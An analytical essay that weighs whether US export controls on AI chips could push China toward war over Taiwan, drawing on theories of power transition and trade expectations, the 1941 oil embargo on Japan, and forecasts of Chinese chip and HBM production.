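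On Chan's measure, chip controls could keep China away from parity, and the theory would then predict a lower risk of war. But the controls may also increase Chinese dissatisfaction with an order in which Washington decides which computers China may buy. 9DASHLINE's *The problem is not a power transition* argues that China will never overtake the United States and its partners, and that the danger comes from the gap between the status China thinks it deserves and the status it has. Power-transition theory therefore predicts that the controls have two opposite effects on the risk of war, and its researchers can't tell which is larger because they have no agreed measure of dissatisfaction.

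### Dominant states that fear decline

A rising state has good reason to avoid a war today because it will be stronger later. Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) concludes that major wars usually begin with a dominant military power that expects its decline to be deep and irreversible. Copeland defines a major war as one that involves all the great powers and threatens the survival of some of them. A war confined to Taiwan would not meet this definition, although one that drew in the United States might.

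Copeland distinguishes between military power, economic power and potential power, which is the population, resources and technology that a country can later turn into economic strength. A state that leads in military power but trails in the other two has the most to fear, because it can't restore its position by spending more on its army. In 1914, Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice its population and was industrialising quickly. Copeland explains Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 in the same way.

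The number of great powers also affects whether a state will risk war. If there are several, a state must be much stronger than each of the others to risk fighting them all, but a state with only one rival to defeat may take the risk even if the two are equal or it is somewhat weaker.

China does not look much like Copeland's Germany, which had a strong army but weak long-term prospects. China is not the world's dominant military power (the United States spent 2.8 times as much on defence in 2019, according to Chan), and its forces are still catching up with the size of its economy. It also has a huge industrial base and a much larger population than the United States.

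The theory fits better if the United States and China are treated as the only two great powers, because China then need not be dominant. It also fits better if the analysis is limited to East Asia, where China can concentrate its forces and the United States has to operate far from home. Levy complains that researchers have neglected how regional power shifts differ from global ones, and the Taiwan case may involve both. Even with these adjustments, China's leaders would have to expect a deep decline. Since most of the trends favour them, they would have to believe that AI will matter more than all the other trends together.

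The United States fits the role of declining dominant state better than China does. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition* argues that Washington has been competing preventively to halt China's rise, and that nuclear weapons confine such contests to diplomacy. Chip controls fit this description because they target a source of future strength without using force. If this is right, China is in the position Russia held in 1914, and Copeland's reasoning implies that it would avoid a fight as long as it can keep growing despite the controls.

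### Rising states whose growth stalls

In *China Is a Declining Power*, Brands and Beckley (2021) think that China's relative power is near its peak and will soon fade, and they compare it to Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. They reject the view that a confident China is about to overtake the United States. They expanded the argument in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*. According to a review in The Strategist, the book describes a country that is still rising militarily but already declining economically and demographically while other governments organise against it, which leaves it little time to get what it wants.

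In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, the academic version of his argument, Beckley (2023) defines a peaking power as a rising power whose boom has slowed but not yet stopped. He calls these the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years. He argues that fast growth gives a state the means to expand, and a long slowdown then gives it a motive, because its leaders look abroad for ways to revive the economy. His cases include American imperialism in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the First World War and Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2014.

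Beckley reports in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that China's growth rate halved in a decade, and he expects it to fall further because of debt, ageing, scarce resources and foreign protectionism. He and Brands project that China will lose about 70 million working-age adults between 2020 and 2035 and gain 130 million older people. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* repeats these figures and accepts that ageing will burden public finances, but still advises Washington not to base its policy on the idea that China is peaking.

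The historical cases are weaker evidence about Taiwan than they first appear. The United States took Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain in 1898, and Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. Both attacked much weaker countries and did not expect to fight a great power. These cases show that a slowing state may expand where expansion is easy, but taking Taiwan would be easy only if the United States stayed out.

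Germany did risk a war between great powers in 1914, but the case fits all three theories, so it gives little reason to prefer one over the others. Organski and Kugler treat Germany as a challenger near parity with Britain, Copeland as a dominant power afraid of Russia, and Brands and Beckley as a power at its peak.

Beckley also mixes a long-term peak with a short-term opportunity. He told Tufts Now (2022) that China had a window to use force against Taiwan this decade because American and Taiwanese forces had not adapted to China's military strategy. In Levy's terms, this is closer to opportunism than to prevention. More missiles and better-defended bases could close that window regardless of Chinese growth.

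Chip export controls are only a small part of the thesis, as one of several foreign barriers that could slow the Chinese economy. To trigger Beckley's mechanism, they would have to slow it considerably. A chip shortage that hurt AI companies while the rest of the economy kept growing would not make China a peaking power by his definition.

### Declining powers that pull back

In *Graceful Decline* (2011), MacDonald and Parent tested the belief that declining great powers have few options short of preventive war. They studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking by GDP and stayed down for several years. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, 11 to 15 of these states (61% to 83%) retrenched, meaning they gave up risky commitments, relied more on allies or cut military spending. The faster a state declined, the more it retrenched and the less likely it was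 to start or escalate disputes.

Their 2018 book reduced the list to 16 cases and reached a similar result. According to Defense One (2018), most of the states cut back promptly and in proportion to their decline, because overspending would have risked their independence. Joseph Parent told the University of Notre Dame that decline is "one of the biggest causes of peace".

Kyle Haynes and William Thompson challenged the original article in the exchange *Decline and Retrenchment* (2012). Between three and seven of the article's 18 cases did not end in retrenchment, and one exception among great powers can be catastrophic. Retrenchment is also easier when a government can leave a distant colony or base. Over Taiwan, it would mean putting off unification, which Beijing has already done for 77 years.

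MacDonald and Parent wrote twelve years before Beckley's article, and their findings do not directly contradict his. They studied states that others had overtaken, while he studies states that are still rising, but more slowly than before. By their measure China has not begun to decline, because no country has overtaken it. Their evidence is stronger against the next step in the argument, that a China in real decline would become aggressive. If their pattern held, China would become more careful the more steeply it declined.

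### A China that gains ships and loses ground in compute

Whether China counts as rising or declining can depend heavily on the measure used. Suppose that over ten years its navy and economy grow steadily as a percentage of their American counterparts, while its installed AI compute falls by half as a percentage of the American total.

| Measure | Now | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 75 | 87.5 | 100 |
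| Economy | 70 | 77.5 | 85 |
| Installed AI compute | 30 | 21 | 15 |

The fall in the last row could happen even if China gained chips. If Chinese compute grew by 50% a year and American compute by 61%, China would have 58 times its initial compute after a decade, but its compute relative to America's would halve.

The three theories give these predictions, according to which measure China's leaders watch:

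| Theory | Navy | Economy | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Danger from year 2, at 80% | Danger from year 7, at 80% | Danger recedes |
| Copeland | Wait | Wait | Act before the decline takes effect, if it looks deep and permanent |
| Peaking power | No stall, so little danger | Danger only if growth slows sharply | Danger only if the shortage slows the whole economy |

Leaders will presumably watch more than one measure. If they take a weighted average in which the navy and the economy count equally, compute needs a weight of more than 57% for China to appear weaker in year 10 than today, which is a lot for one technology. But this average assumes that each kind of power contributes separately to the total. If AI multiplies the value of ships and factories, a geometric average is more suitable, because halving any component then has the same proportional effect however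 small the component was. Compute then needs a weight of only about 26%. Leaders who agree on every figure in the table could therefore disagree about whether China is rising.

A state that is catching up more slowly is still gaining on its rival. Suppose China's economy is 70% the size of America's and has been gaining three percentage points a year, which would bring it level in a decade. If the gain drops to one point a year, parity is 30 years away, and in five years China will be at 75% instead of the 85% it once expected. It will still be stronger relative to the United States than it is now, so its window is not closing. Beckley accepts, in a passage quoted on a Tufts University site, that slumps may not change the balance of power immediately.

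Psychology could still make a slowdown dangerous. Chan draws on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Chinese leaders may experience 75% as a loss if they compare it with the 85% they had expected, but they will see progress if they compare it with today's 70%. Similarly, chip controls that slow China's approach to American compute remove a hoped-for gain, while controls that push it further behind cause a relative decline. Forecasts differ on which is happening.

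A Chinese leader convinced that AI will eventually decide the military balance may still prefer to wait. Suppose that American AI begins to affect combat in the Taiwan Strait only in year 6, and that China's navy keeps gaining strength until then. China's chances in a war would be best around year 5, and attacking this year would mean fighting without the ships it could have built by then.

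## Trade cut-offs and the case of Japan in 1941

A state benefits from waiting for a stronger navy only if it can keep its ships supplied. In the summer of 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, cutting off most of its supply, and less than five months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. People who fear that chip controls could provoke China often cite this case, which is also central to Copeland's theory of trade and war.

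### Trade expectations theory

Liberal scholars argue that trade prevents war because fighting would cost the trading partners their profits. Realists, who see international politics as a contest for power and security, reply that trade makes a country depend on goods a rival can withhold, which gives it a reason to seize the source. In his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland accepts that both effects exist. He thinks which is stronger depends on trade expectations, meaning leaders' beliefs about their future access to goods and markets rather than current trade.

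Trade makes a country richer and stronger, but also makes its economy depend on foreign suppliers and customers. Leaders who expect this trade to continue have a lot to lose from a war, so they behave cautiously. But if they expect to be cut off, they foresee a long economic decline followed by a military one, and may decide to fight while they still can. Two countries that trade the same amount today can therefore behave in opposite ways.

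Copeland gives a numerical example in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), where he debates his book with three reviewers. A country produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the country has specialised and can no longer make everything it needs. Copeland measures the country's dependence as the full drop of 25 units, while a liberal would count only the 10 it gained from trade and a realist only the 15 by which output falls below the original 100.

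In the same example, the country's expectations about trade affect how much it would lose by going to war. Let q be the chance that trade continues if the country keeps the peace. Its expected output in peace is then 85 + 25q, while a war that ends all trade leaves it with 85. Such a war lowers expected output by 22.5 units when q is 0.9, but by only 5 when q is 0.2. If conquest would fully replace the lost imports, war would instead raise expected output by 25 × (1 − q), or 20 units when q is 0.2, before counting the costs of fighting. In the earlier model of preventive war, a feared cut-off therefore lowers the cost of war, c, and may also lower p2, the chance of winning later.

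Fear of a cut-off can also make one more likely. A country that builds up its navy to protect its imports looks more aggressive, so its suppliers restrict trade further, and its fear grows. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral. He expects governments to see the danger and try diplomacy first.

Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis, war or reconciliation between great powers from 1790 to 1991. He found that it explained at least part of what leaders did in 26 of them, while the liberal theory did so in 3. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, objects that the sample leaves out pairs of countries that traded heavily and hardly quarrelled, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Trade may have kept the peace in those cases, so the count probably understates how often it does.

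Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, points out that a country can recover from a cut-off and return to 100 by learning to make things for itself again. Copeland answers that recovery takes time, and that a country back at 100 after five years has still fallen behind if its rivals have reached 120 or 130. For China, much depends on how long it would take to replace the restricted chips with its own.

### The 2022 essay on Taiwan

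*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, applied the theory to Taiwan. It appeared that August, a few weeks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited the island. China responded to the visit with missile launches and large exercises and blocked some Taiwanese farm goods, but it did not restrict trade in chips. Copeland attributes this restraint to China's dependence on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips.

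He then argues that the same dependence could make China dangerous. China's hopes of catching up with the United States depend on Taiwanese chips, he writes, much as Japan's position in the 1930s depended on American and British oil. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off those chips, they might seize Taiwan immediately to avoid a long decline. As evidence that the idea is not far-fetched, he cites a prominent Chinese economist who said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

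That economist was talking about sanctions on most of China's trade and finance, which would go far beyond a ban on some chips. Copeland also warns most strongly about broad restrictions. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, his later book *A World Safe for Commerce* argues that all-out economic containment, combined with interference in China's domestic affairs, could push China towards conflict over Taiwan.

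The essay also gives reasons for Beijing to hold back. Sanctions as severe as those on Russia would devastate China, which imports much of its energy and depends on exporting manufactured goods, and an attack might accidentally destroy Taiwan's chip plants. Copeland therefore does not predict a war. He thinks American policy can keep China's expectations of future trade high enough to prevent one.

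### From export licences to war

Japan's army had wanted economic self-sufficiency since the First World War. The historian Michael Barnhart, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, says that Japanese officers blamed Germany's defeat on its reliance on imports that the British navy could stop. Japan was even more exposed, as it imported about 90% of its petroleum, mostly from the United States. The army's solution was to expand the empire until it contained what Japan lacked, but the war it began in China in 1937 used up scarce materials and antagonised the United States, which sold them to Japan.

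| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | The United States ends its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan |
| July 1940 | Roosevelt gains power to restrict exports and stops sales of high-octane aviation fuel and some steel and scrap |
| September 1940 | Washington bans all scrap iron exports to Japan; Japan allies with Germany and Italy |
| December 1940 to January 1941 | Washington adds iron ore, steel, copper and other metals |
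| 2 July 1941 | Japan's leaders decide to take bases in southern Indochina, even at the risk of war |
| 26 July 1941 | Roosevelt freezes Japanese assets |
| 6 September 1941 | Japan's leaders give diplomacy until early October |
| 5 November 1941 | They set a new deadline in late November |
| 1 December 1941 | They decide on war |

Under the freeze, a Japanese importer could still legally buy oil, but needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to pay with frozen dollars. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) says that Roosevelt intended to let some oil through because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia). But officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every application. When Roosevelt found out in August, he let the refusals stand.

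Britain and the Dutch authorities froze Japanese assets as well. Japan lost about 80% of its oil supply and between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

Estimates of how long Japan's oil would last depended on how much fighting was assumed. Record puts the stockpile at 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In September, the head of the planning board warned that the most important stocks would run out by the following June or July. CIMSEC, which publishes on naval affairs, puts the stockpile at about 54 million barrels, or roughly 17 months of imports at the 1940 rate.

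Japan's leaders disagreed about how to respond to the shortage. Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that Nagano at first doubted Japan could win and advised leaving the German alliance and settling with Washington. By September Nagano was arguing that war had become necessary and that it was better to fight sooner. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, still wanted a deal and asked his war minister, Hideki Tojo, to give way on withdrawing troops from China. Tojo refused, and when Konoe resigned in October, Tojo replaced him.

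Japan was running out of oil, and its navy was also about to fall further behind America's. In late 1941 it had 70% of the American navy's tonnage. Japanese planners correctly expected American shipbuilding to reduce that to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Few of them thought Japan could win a long war. They hoped to seize South-East Asia, fortify the western Pacific and inflict such heavy losses on the Americans at each island that Washington would agree to a settlement.

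### How much the embargo mattered

Historians disagree about whether there would have been a war without the embargo. Record quotes the political scientist Bruce Russett, who thought that Japan would not have attacked without it. But Record stresses that Japan chose to move south on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, and that the freeze was a response to that move. He attributes the attack to both the threat of economic ruin and pride. Washington would restore trade only if Japan left China and Indochina, and no faction in Tokyo would give up the empire.

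The historian Nicholas Mulder adds in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* that the United States could not have kept exporting at the old rate while rearming and supplying Britain and China. Japan would therefore have faced some shortage under any policy.

Copeland agrees with Shea that Japan was determined to attack somebody in 1941. He thinks that if Washington had restored the oil, Japan would have used it to invade the Soviet Union, which was then struggling to survive a German invasion, and that Roosevelt kept the sanctions partly to prevent this. On his account, the embargo explains why Japan fought the United States rather than the Soviet Union, but not why it went to war at all. Fordham looks to Japanese politics for part of that explanation, since assassinations had helped produce a leadership unwilling to compromise.

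The embargo therefore explains Japan's choice of target and date better than its willingness to fight. It is still relevant to Taiwan, where the question is whether controls could bring forward a war that China might otherwise fight later or never. But Japan also chose the date partly because it was losing ground to the United States in the naval race, whereas China's navy is gaining on the American one.

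### Oil and chips compared

Oil is used up when a ship burns it, but an AI chip usually works for several years. If foreign supplies of AI chips stopped tomorrow, China would still have nearly all its installed compute in 18 months, whereas Japan's oil would have almost run out in that time. China would lose ground only relative to the United States. If America started with three times as many installed chips as China and increased its total by 61% a year while China added none, its lead would be almost eight to one after two years. Copeland's theory is about relative decline, so this would still give China reason to worry, but it would not set a date by which China had to act.

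Japan could also hope to replace the lost oil by seizing the Dutch East Indies, which produced only 3% of the world's oil but enough to meet Japan's import needs. China, by contrast, might be unable to run Taiwan's chip plants even if it captured them intact, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and materials.

In one respect, though, the comparison understates the danger. American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan, so Beijing could be tempted to cut off that supply even if it had no hope of capturing the factories. Japan had no equivalent motive to wreck the Indies' oilfields, because the United States produced 63% of the world's petroleum in 1940 and their loss would not have weakened it much.

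Japan had only poor substitutes for imported oil. It had adopted a German process for turning coal into fuel, but its synthetic production of about three million barrels a year was only 8% of its 1940 imports. A Chinese AI company can use older Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend processors or, within the new limits, rented compute abroad. These are slower or scarcer than the best American chips, but a developer can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them or waiting longer for a result. Beijing has even held back approved H200s, whereas Japan's diplomats spent the autumn of 1941 trying to restart oil shipments.

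The military effects differ just as much. Tojo warned in November 1941 that within two years Japan would have no petroleum for military use and its ships would stop moving. In a September address held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, the war minister told students to economise because fuel was short. China's ships, aircraft and missiles can operate without the newest AI chips, though a shortage could leave its military weaker than it would otherwise be in areas such as intelligence analysis or autonomous weapons.

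The most important difference may be how much trade was cut off. Japan had already lost most of its foreign trade when it attacked, so it had little left to lose by going to war. The chip controls leave the great majority of China's trade alone. In the numerical example, China still has a high q for most of what it buys and sells, and an attack on Taiwan would put all of that trade at risk. Copeland's theory, applied to the whole Chinese economy, therefore predicts more restraint than his chip example suggests.

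### What carries over from 1941

The parallel is closer in how the two governments see their position. Japanese nationalists spoke of an "ABCD encirclement" by America, Britain, China and the Dutch. Mulder told ChinaTalk that the chip restrictions come from much the same group, with Japan and China having swapped places, though he did not think the situations were the same yet. A critic quoted by Fortune (2022) called the first controls part of an "economic containment strategy". China complained to the World Trade Organization that December, which suggests it was angry but still had some faith in ordinary remedies.

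A government that feels encircled may treat each new restriction as a sign of worse to come. Japan's leaders reasoned this way in September 1941. According to a paper prepared for the emperor, if Japan made concessions, a better-armed United States would "demand more and more". A Chinese planner could draw a similar conclusion as export controls spread from chips to chipmaking tools, then to memory and rented compute, even if no single step did much damage.

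Washington has not offered China terms like those it offered Japan. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina, and Japan could in principle have regained its oil supply by doing so. In an interview titled *American reaction*, the historian Akira Iriye said he thought the embargo at first implied only a withdrawal from Indochina. The chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, so although Beijing doesn't face a humiliating ultimatum, it also has no obvious concession to offer that would end them.

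Deadlines did a great deal of harm in 1941 because they left diplomats only weeks to resolve disputes that had lasted for years. In late September, Japan's army and navy chiefs demanded a decision by 15 October because stocks were falling and the best season for operations was approaching. Mulder uses the historian Christopher Clark's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for this sense among leaders that bad odds today will be worse tomorrow.

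The chip controls don't impose that kind of deadline, but a belief about AI might. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American company would build AGI in, say, 2028, and that this would permanently decide the contest with the United States, they could feel pressure to act before then, as Tojo did when Japan's oil was running out. To reach that point, they would need to believe much more than that China was short of chips.

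Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Barnhart told ChinaTalk that most of the State Department shared this confidence because Japan was so dependent. Japan attacked anyway, and the result was disastrous for it. Similarly, the fact that an attack would ruin China is not a safe reason to conclude that it will not attack.

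The case of Japan also shows a risk in licensing. Acheson and his colleagues turned a partial restriction into a total one by refusing to approve the paperwork. The Commerce Department now reviews sales of chips such as the H200 case by case, so future officials could stop a trade that a president had approved, and Beijing might mistake their decision for a change in national policy.

### Chips without the tools to make them

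Copeland proposed in 2022 that Washington assure Beijing it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, while still denying it the Dutch machines needed to make them. China could then keep growing, which would give it a reason to preserve the peace, but it would remain dependent and so have something to lose. He admits that Xi would dislike the arrangement because of that dependence.

Washington did the opposite within two months. Its October 2022 controls covered chips as well as tools, which CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls a "fundamental shift" in export control strategy. The event Copeland feared might provoke an attack had partly happened, and more than four years later China has not attacked. This is evidence against the idea that losing the best AI chips would be enough to start a war.

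It is weaker evidence about a complete cut-off, because most chips are not AI chips and Taiwan still sells China many of these other chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) estimated that Chinese chipmakers could meet only about 6% of the needs of China's consumer electronics industry, and that TSMC covered 70% of the shortfall. Copeland wrote about Taiwanese chips in general, and China has kept much of its access to those.

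The H200 policy of January 2026 was close to what he had proposed, in that Washington would license some good chips but continue to withhold chipmaking tools. Such a promise would be hard to make believable. Shipments had stopped by November, and US policy has changed so often since 2025 that any assurance from one president would last, at best, until the next rule change.

Richard Maass, the third reviewer in the debate edited by McAllister and colleagues, identifies another problem, this one within the theory itself. If trade strengthens the dependent country, its supplier has a growing incentive to cut it off later. Copeland replies that suppliers also want a reputation for reliability because it helps them win cooperation. But the United States has already shown that it will restrict chips to protect its lead. The remedy is meant to ease China's fear of being cut off, yet withholding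 the tools would preserve the United States' ability to restrict chips again.

Beijing may not want the bargain. The Hoover Institution's *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) traces Xi's campaign for chip self-sufficiency to guidelines issued in 2014, eight years before the controls. The guidelines aimed to meet 70% of Chinese demand from domestic production by 2025. Japan's army pursued self-sufficiency by conquering territory because oil and ore can only be extracted where there are deposits. China can instead build chip factories at home, and large imports of American chips would take customers away from them. This may be one reason Chinese officials held back the H200s.

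A narrower promise would be easier to believe. Washington could promise not to extend the controls to ordinary chips or impose sanctions like those on Russia as long as China does not use force. Washington would have its own reason to keep this promise, because breaking it would badly hurt American and Taiwanese companies. The promise would do nothing about the computing gap, but it would address the threat of a broad cut-off, which Copeland's theory and the Japanese case give the most reason to worry about.

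## Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking and the computing gap

Chinese leaders would see AI chips as a reason to attack Taiwan soon only if they expected the computing gap to keep widening. Most forecasters think the United States will still be well ahead in 2030. They disagree about whether its lead will grow or shrink before then, because they make different assumptions about how many AI chips China can make and how many it can get from abroad.

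Most of these forecasts count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The measure ignores memory, networking and software. Immature software makes Chinese chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, although some of them have good memory for their speed.

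### What limits Chinese output

SMIC, China's largest foundry, has to make Huawei's AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines than one exposure allows. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches 224 million. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects it to keep roughly a twofold advantage through 2030.

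Many of SMIC's dies also don't work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put SMIC's yield, the share of good dies on a wafer, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same class of process. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

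Size may explain part of the difference, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 0.7^(800/137), or 12%. This is probably why Huawei reduced the size of the two dies in its chips from about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C of 2025 to about 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. The change would raise the yield per die from 18% to 35% under the phone example's assumptions, but it also made the chip slower.

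SMIC is nevertheless adding capacity quickly. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that the supply of logic dies would no longer limit Huawei's production. TSMC still has more than eleven times the advanced capacity of SMIC and Huawei, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The study calculates that China could make the logic dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields were poor and a quarter of its advanced capacity went to Ascends. The figure would be over 6 million if half the capacity went to Ascends and half the dies worked.

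New capacity is slow to produce finished chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor. TSMC needs about three months for similar chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, which would leave Huawei dependent on smugglers and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest HBM maker.

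CXMT's progress has been uneven. DigiTimes reported in October 2025 that the company aimed to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing its successor, HBM3E, in 2027. Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* reported that by April, Korean media doubted CXMT would meet the HBM3 target. In August, Notebookcheck reported that CXMT had begun trial production of HBM3E ahead of plan, but with negligible yields. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier.

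In its forecast, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Downing's report makes the 2026 figure look optimistic. But a year's delay would not stop the expansion, and CXMT has plenty of money to spend because the worldwide memory shortage has raised its revenue and it sold shares to the public in July.

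China's lack of EUV machines matters less for memory than for logic, at least for a while. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* points out that the American company Micron relied on DUV through its 1-beta generation, so CXMT can probably get that far. Going further without EUV would be extremely difficult.

China is stronger in packaging. Its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls cover few of the tools for bonding one die on top of another. Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's less advanced process by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies. Goujon and colleagues think China will have enough electricity in 2030 to match America's total compute, even though Huawei's systems use 2.5 times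 as much energy for the same work.

All these plans rely on imported machines. Goujon and colleagues estimate that foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools. Chinese sales at the five largest foreign toolmakers have fallen by about 3% a year since the spring of 2024, while sales at the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year. The Chinese leader, Naura, makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts that China's own effort to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that may become part of the annual defence budget, could also make the machines already in Chinese plants less useful by pressing ASML and Japanese toolmakers to stop servicing them.

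| Limit | Late 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | About half of TSMC's | Still about half in 2030; Chinese EUV probably later |
| Logic dies | Enough for more chips than HBM supply allows | Enough for 1.2 million to over 6 million Ascends in 2027 |
| HBM | No Chinese maker has volume production | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falls from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 |
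| Packaging | A relative strength | Stacked Ascend chips in 2030 |

### What Huawei and its rivals make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half of the 2026 chips would be a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 would be older 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 would use HBM made in China, and the remaining 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM.

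Together, these Huawei chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, each about seven times as fast as an Ascend, have as much as 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. Its newest system connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. However, chips at opposite ends of the system may have to exchange data through congested links. Software is a bigger weakness. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

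In September, Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. It also admitted that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. The first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

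The gap in annual output could widen or narrow, depending on what one counts. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would make about 100 times as much compute as Huawei in 2028. On the same basis, Nvidia would make about 200 times as much in 2026, so the gap halves in two years. Measured by memory bandwidth, it falls from 71 times to 32. Nvidia's 2026 output is only about 25 times Huawei's when the count includes the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips without HBM. Comparing that broader figure with the 2028 forecast for Chinese HBM alone makes the gap appear to quadruple.

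Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. If China expanded its memory plants very quickly and put 30% of their capacity into HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia is likely to make close to 100 million in 2028. If its output then doubled each year, it would make about 400 million in 2030, or 22 to 33 times as much as Huawei, a much smaller multiple than in 2028.

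Other Chinese companies add to Huawei's total. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Alibaba's chip company T-Head shipped 265,000 AI chips in 2025, and Cambricon and Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. Together with three smaller makers, they shipped just under 700,000, close to Huawei's 812,000. They also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory, so their growth may come partly at Huawei's expense.

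### What 90% self-sufficiency means

TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in August 2026 that Chinese companies would supply 90% of the AI chips sold in China. This is compatible with the Chinese industry's output being a few per cent of Nvidia's, because the forecast measures a share of sales in China rather than output relative to Nvidia's.

| Estimate or forecast | Share | What it measures |
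|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, August 2026 | 90% | Chinese companies' share of AI chips sold in China |
| Bernstein, for 2026 | Up to 92% | The Chinese market apart from Nvidia's expected 8% |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | 66% | Ascend chips with memory that China could make |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | 16% | Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM |
| Goujon and colleagues, 2026 | About 25% | Chinese toolmakers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools |

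Chinese chipmakers' share of sales in China can rise without their making more chips. Chinese buyers received about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which Chinese companies made roughly 1.6 million, or 41%. If Nvidia and AMD had sold nothing, the Chinese share would have been 100%, but buyers would have had 59% fewer chips. Something like this happened in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China. Tom's Hardware asks whether Chinese makers can meet the remaining demand. Beijing's targets have the same weakness. A draft $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres calls for 80% Chinese chips, which would guarantee Huawei customers but not the memory its chips need.

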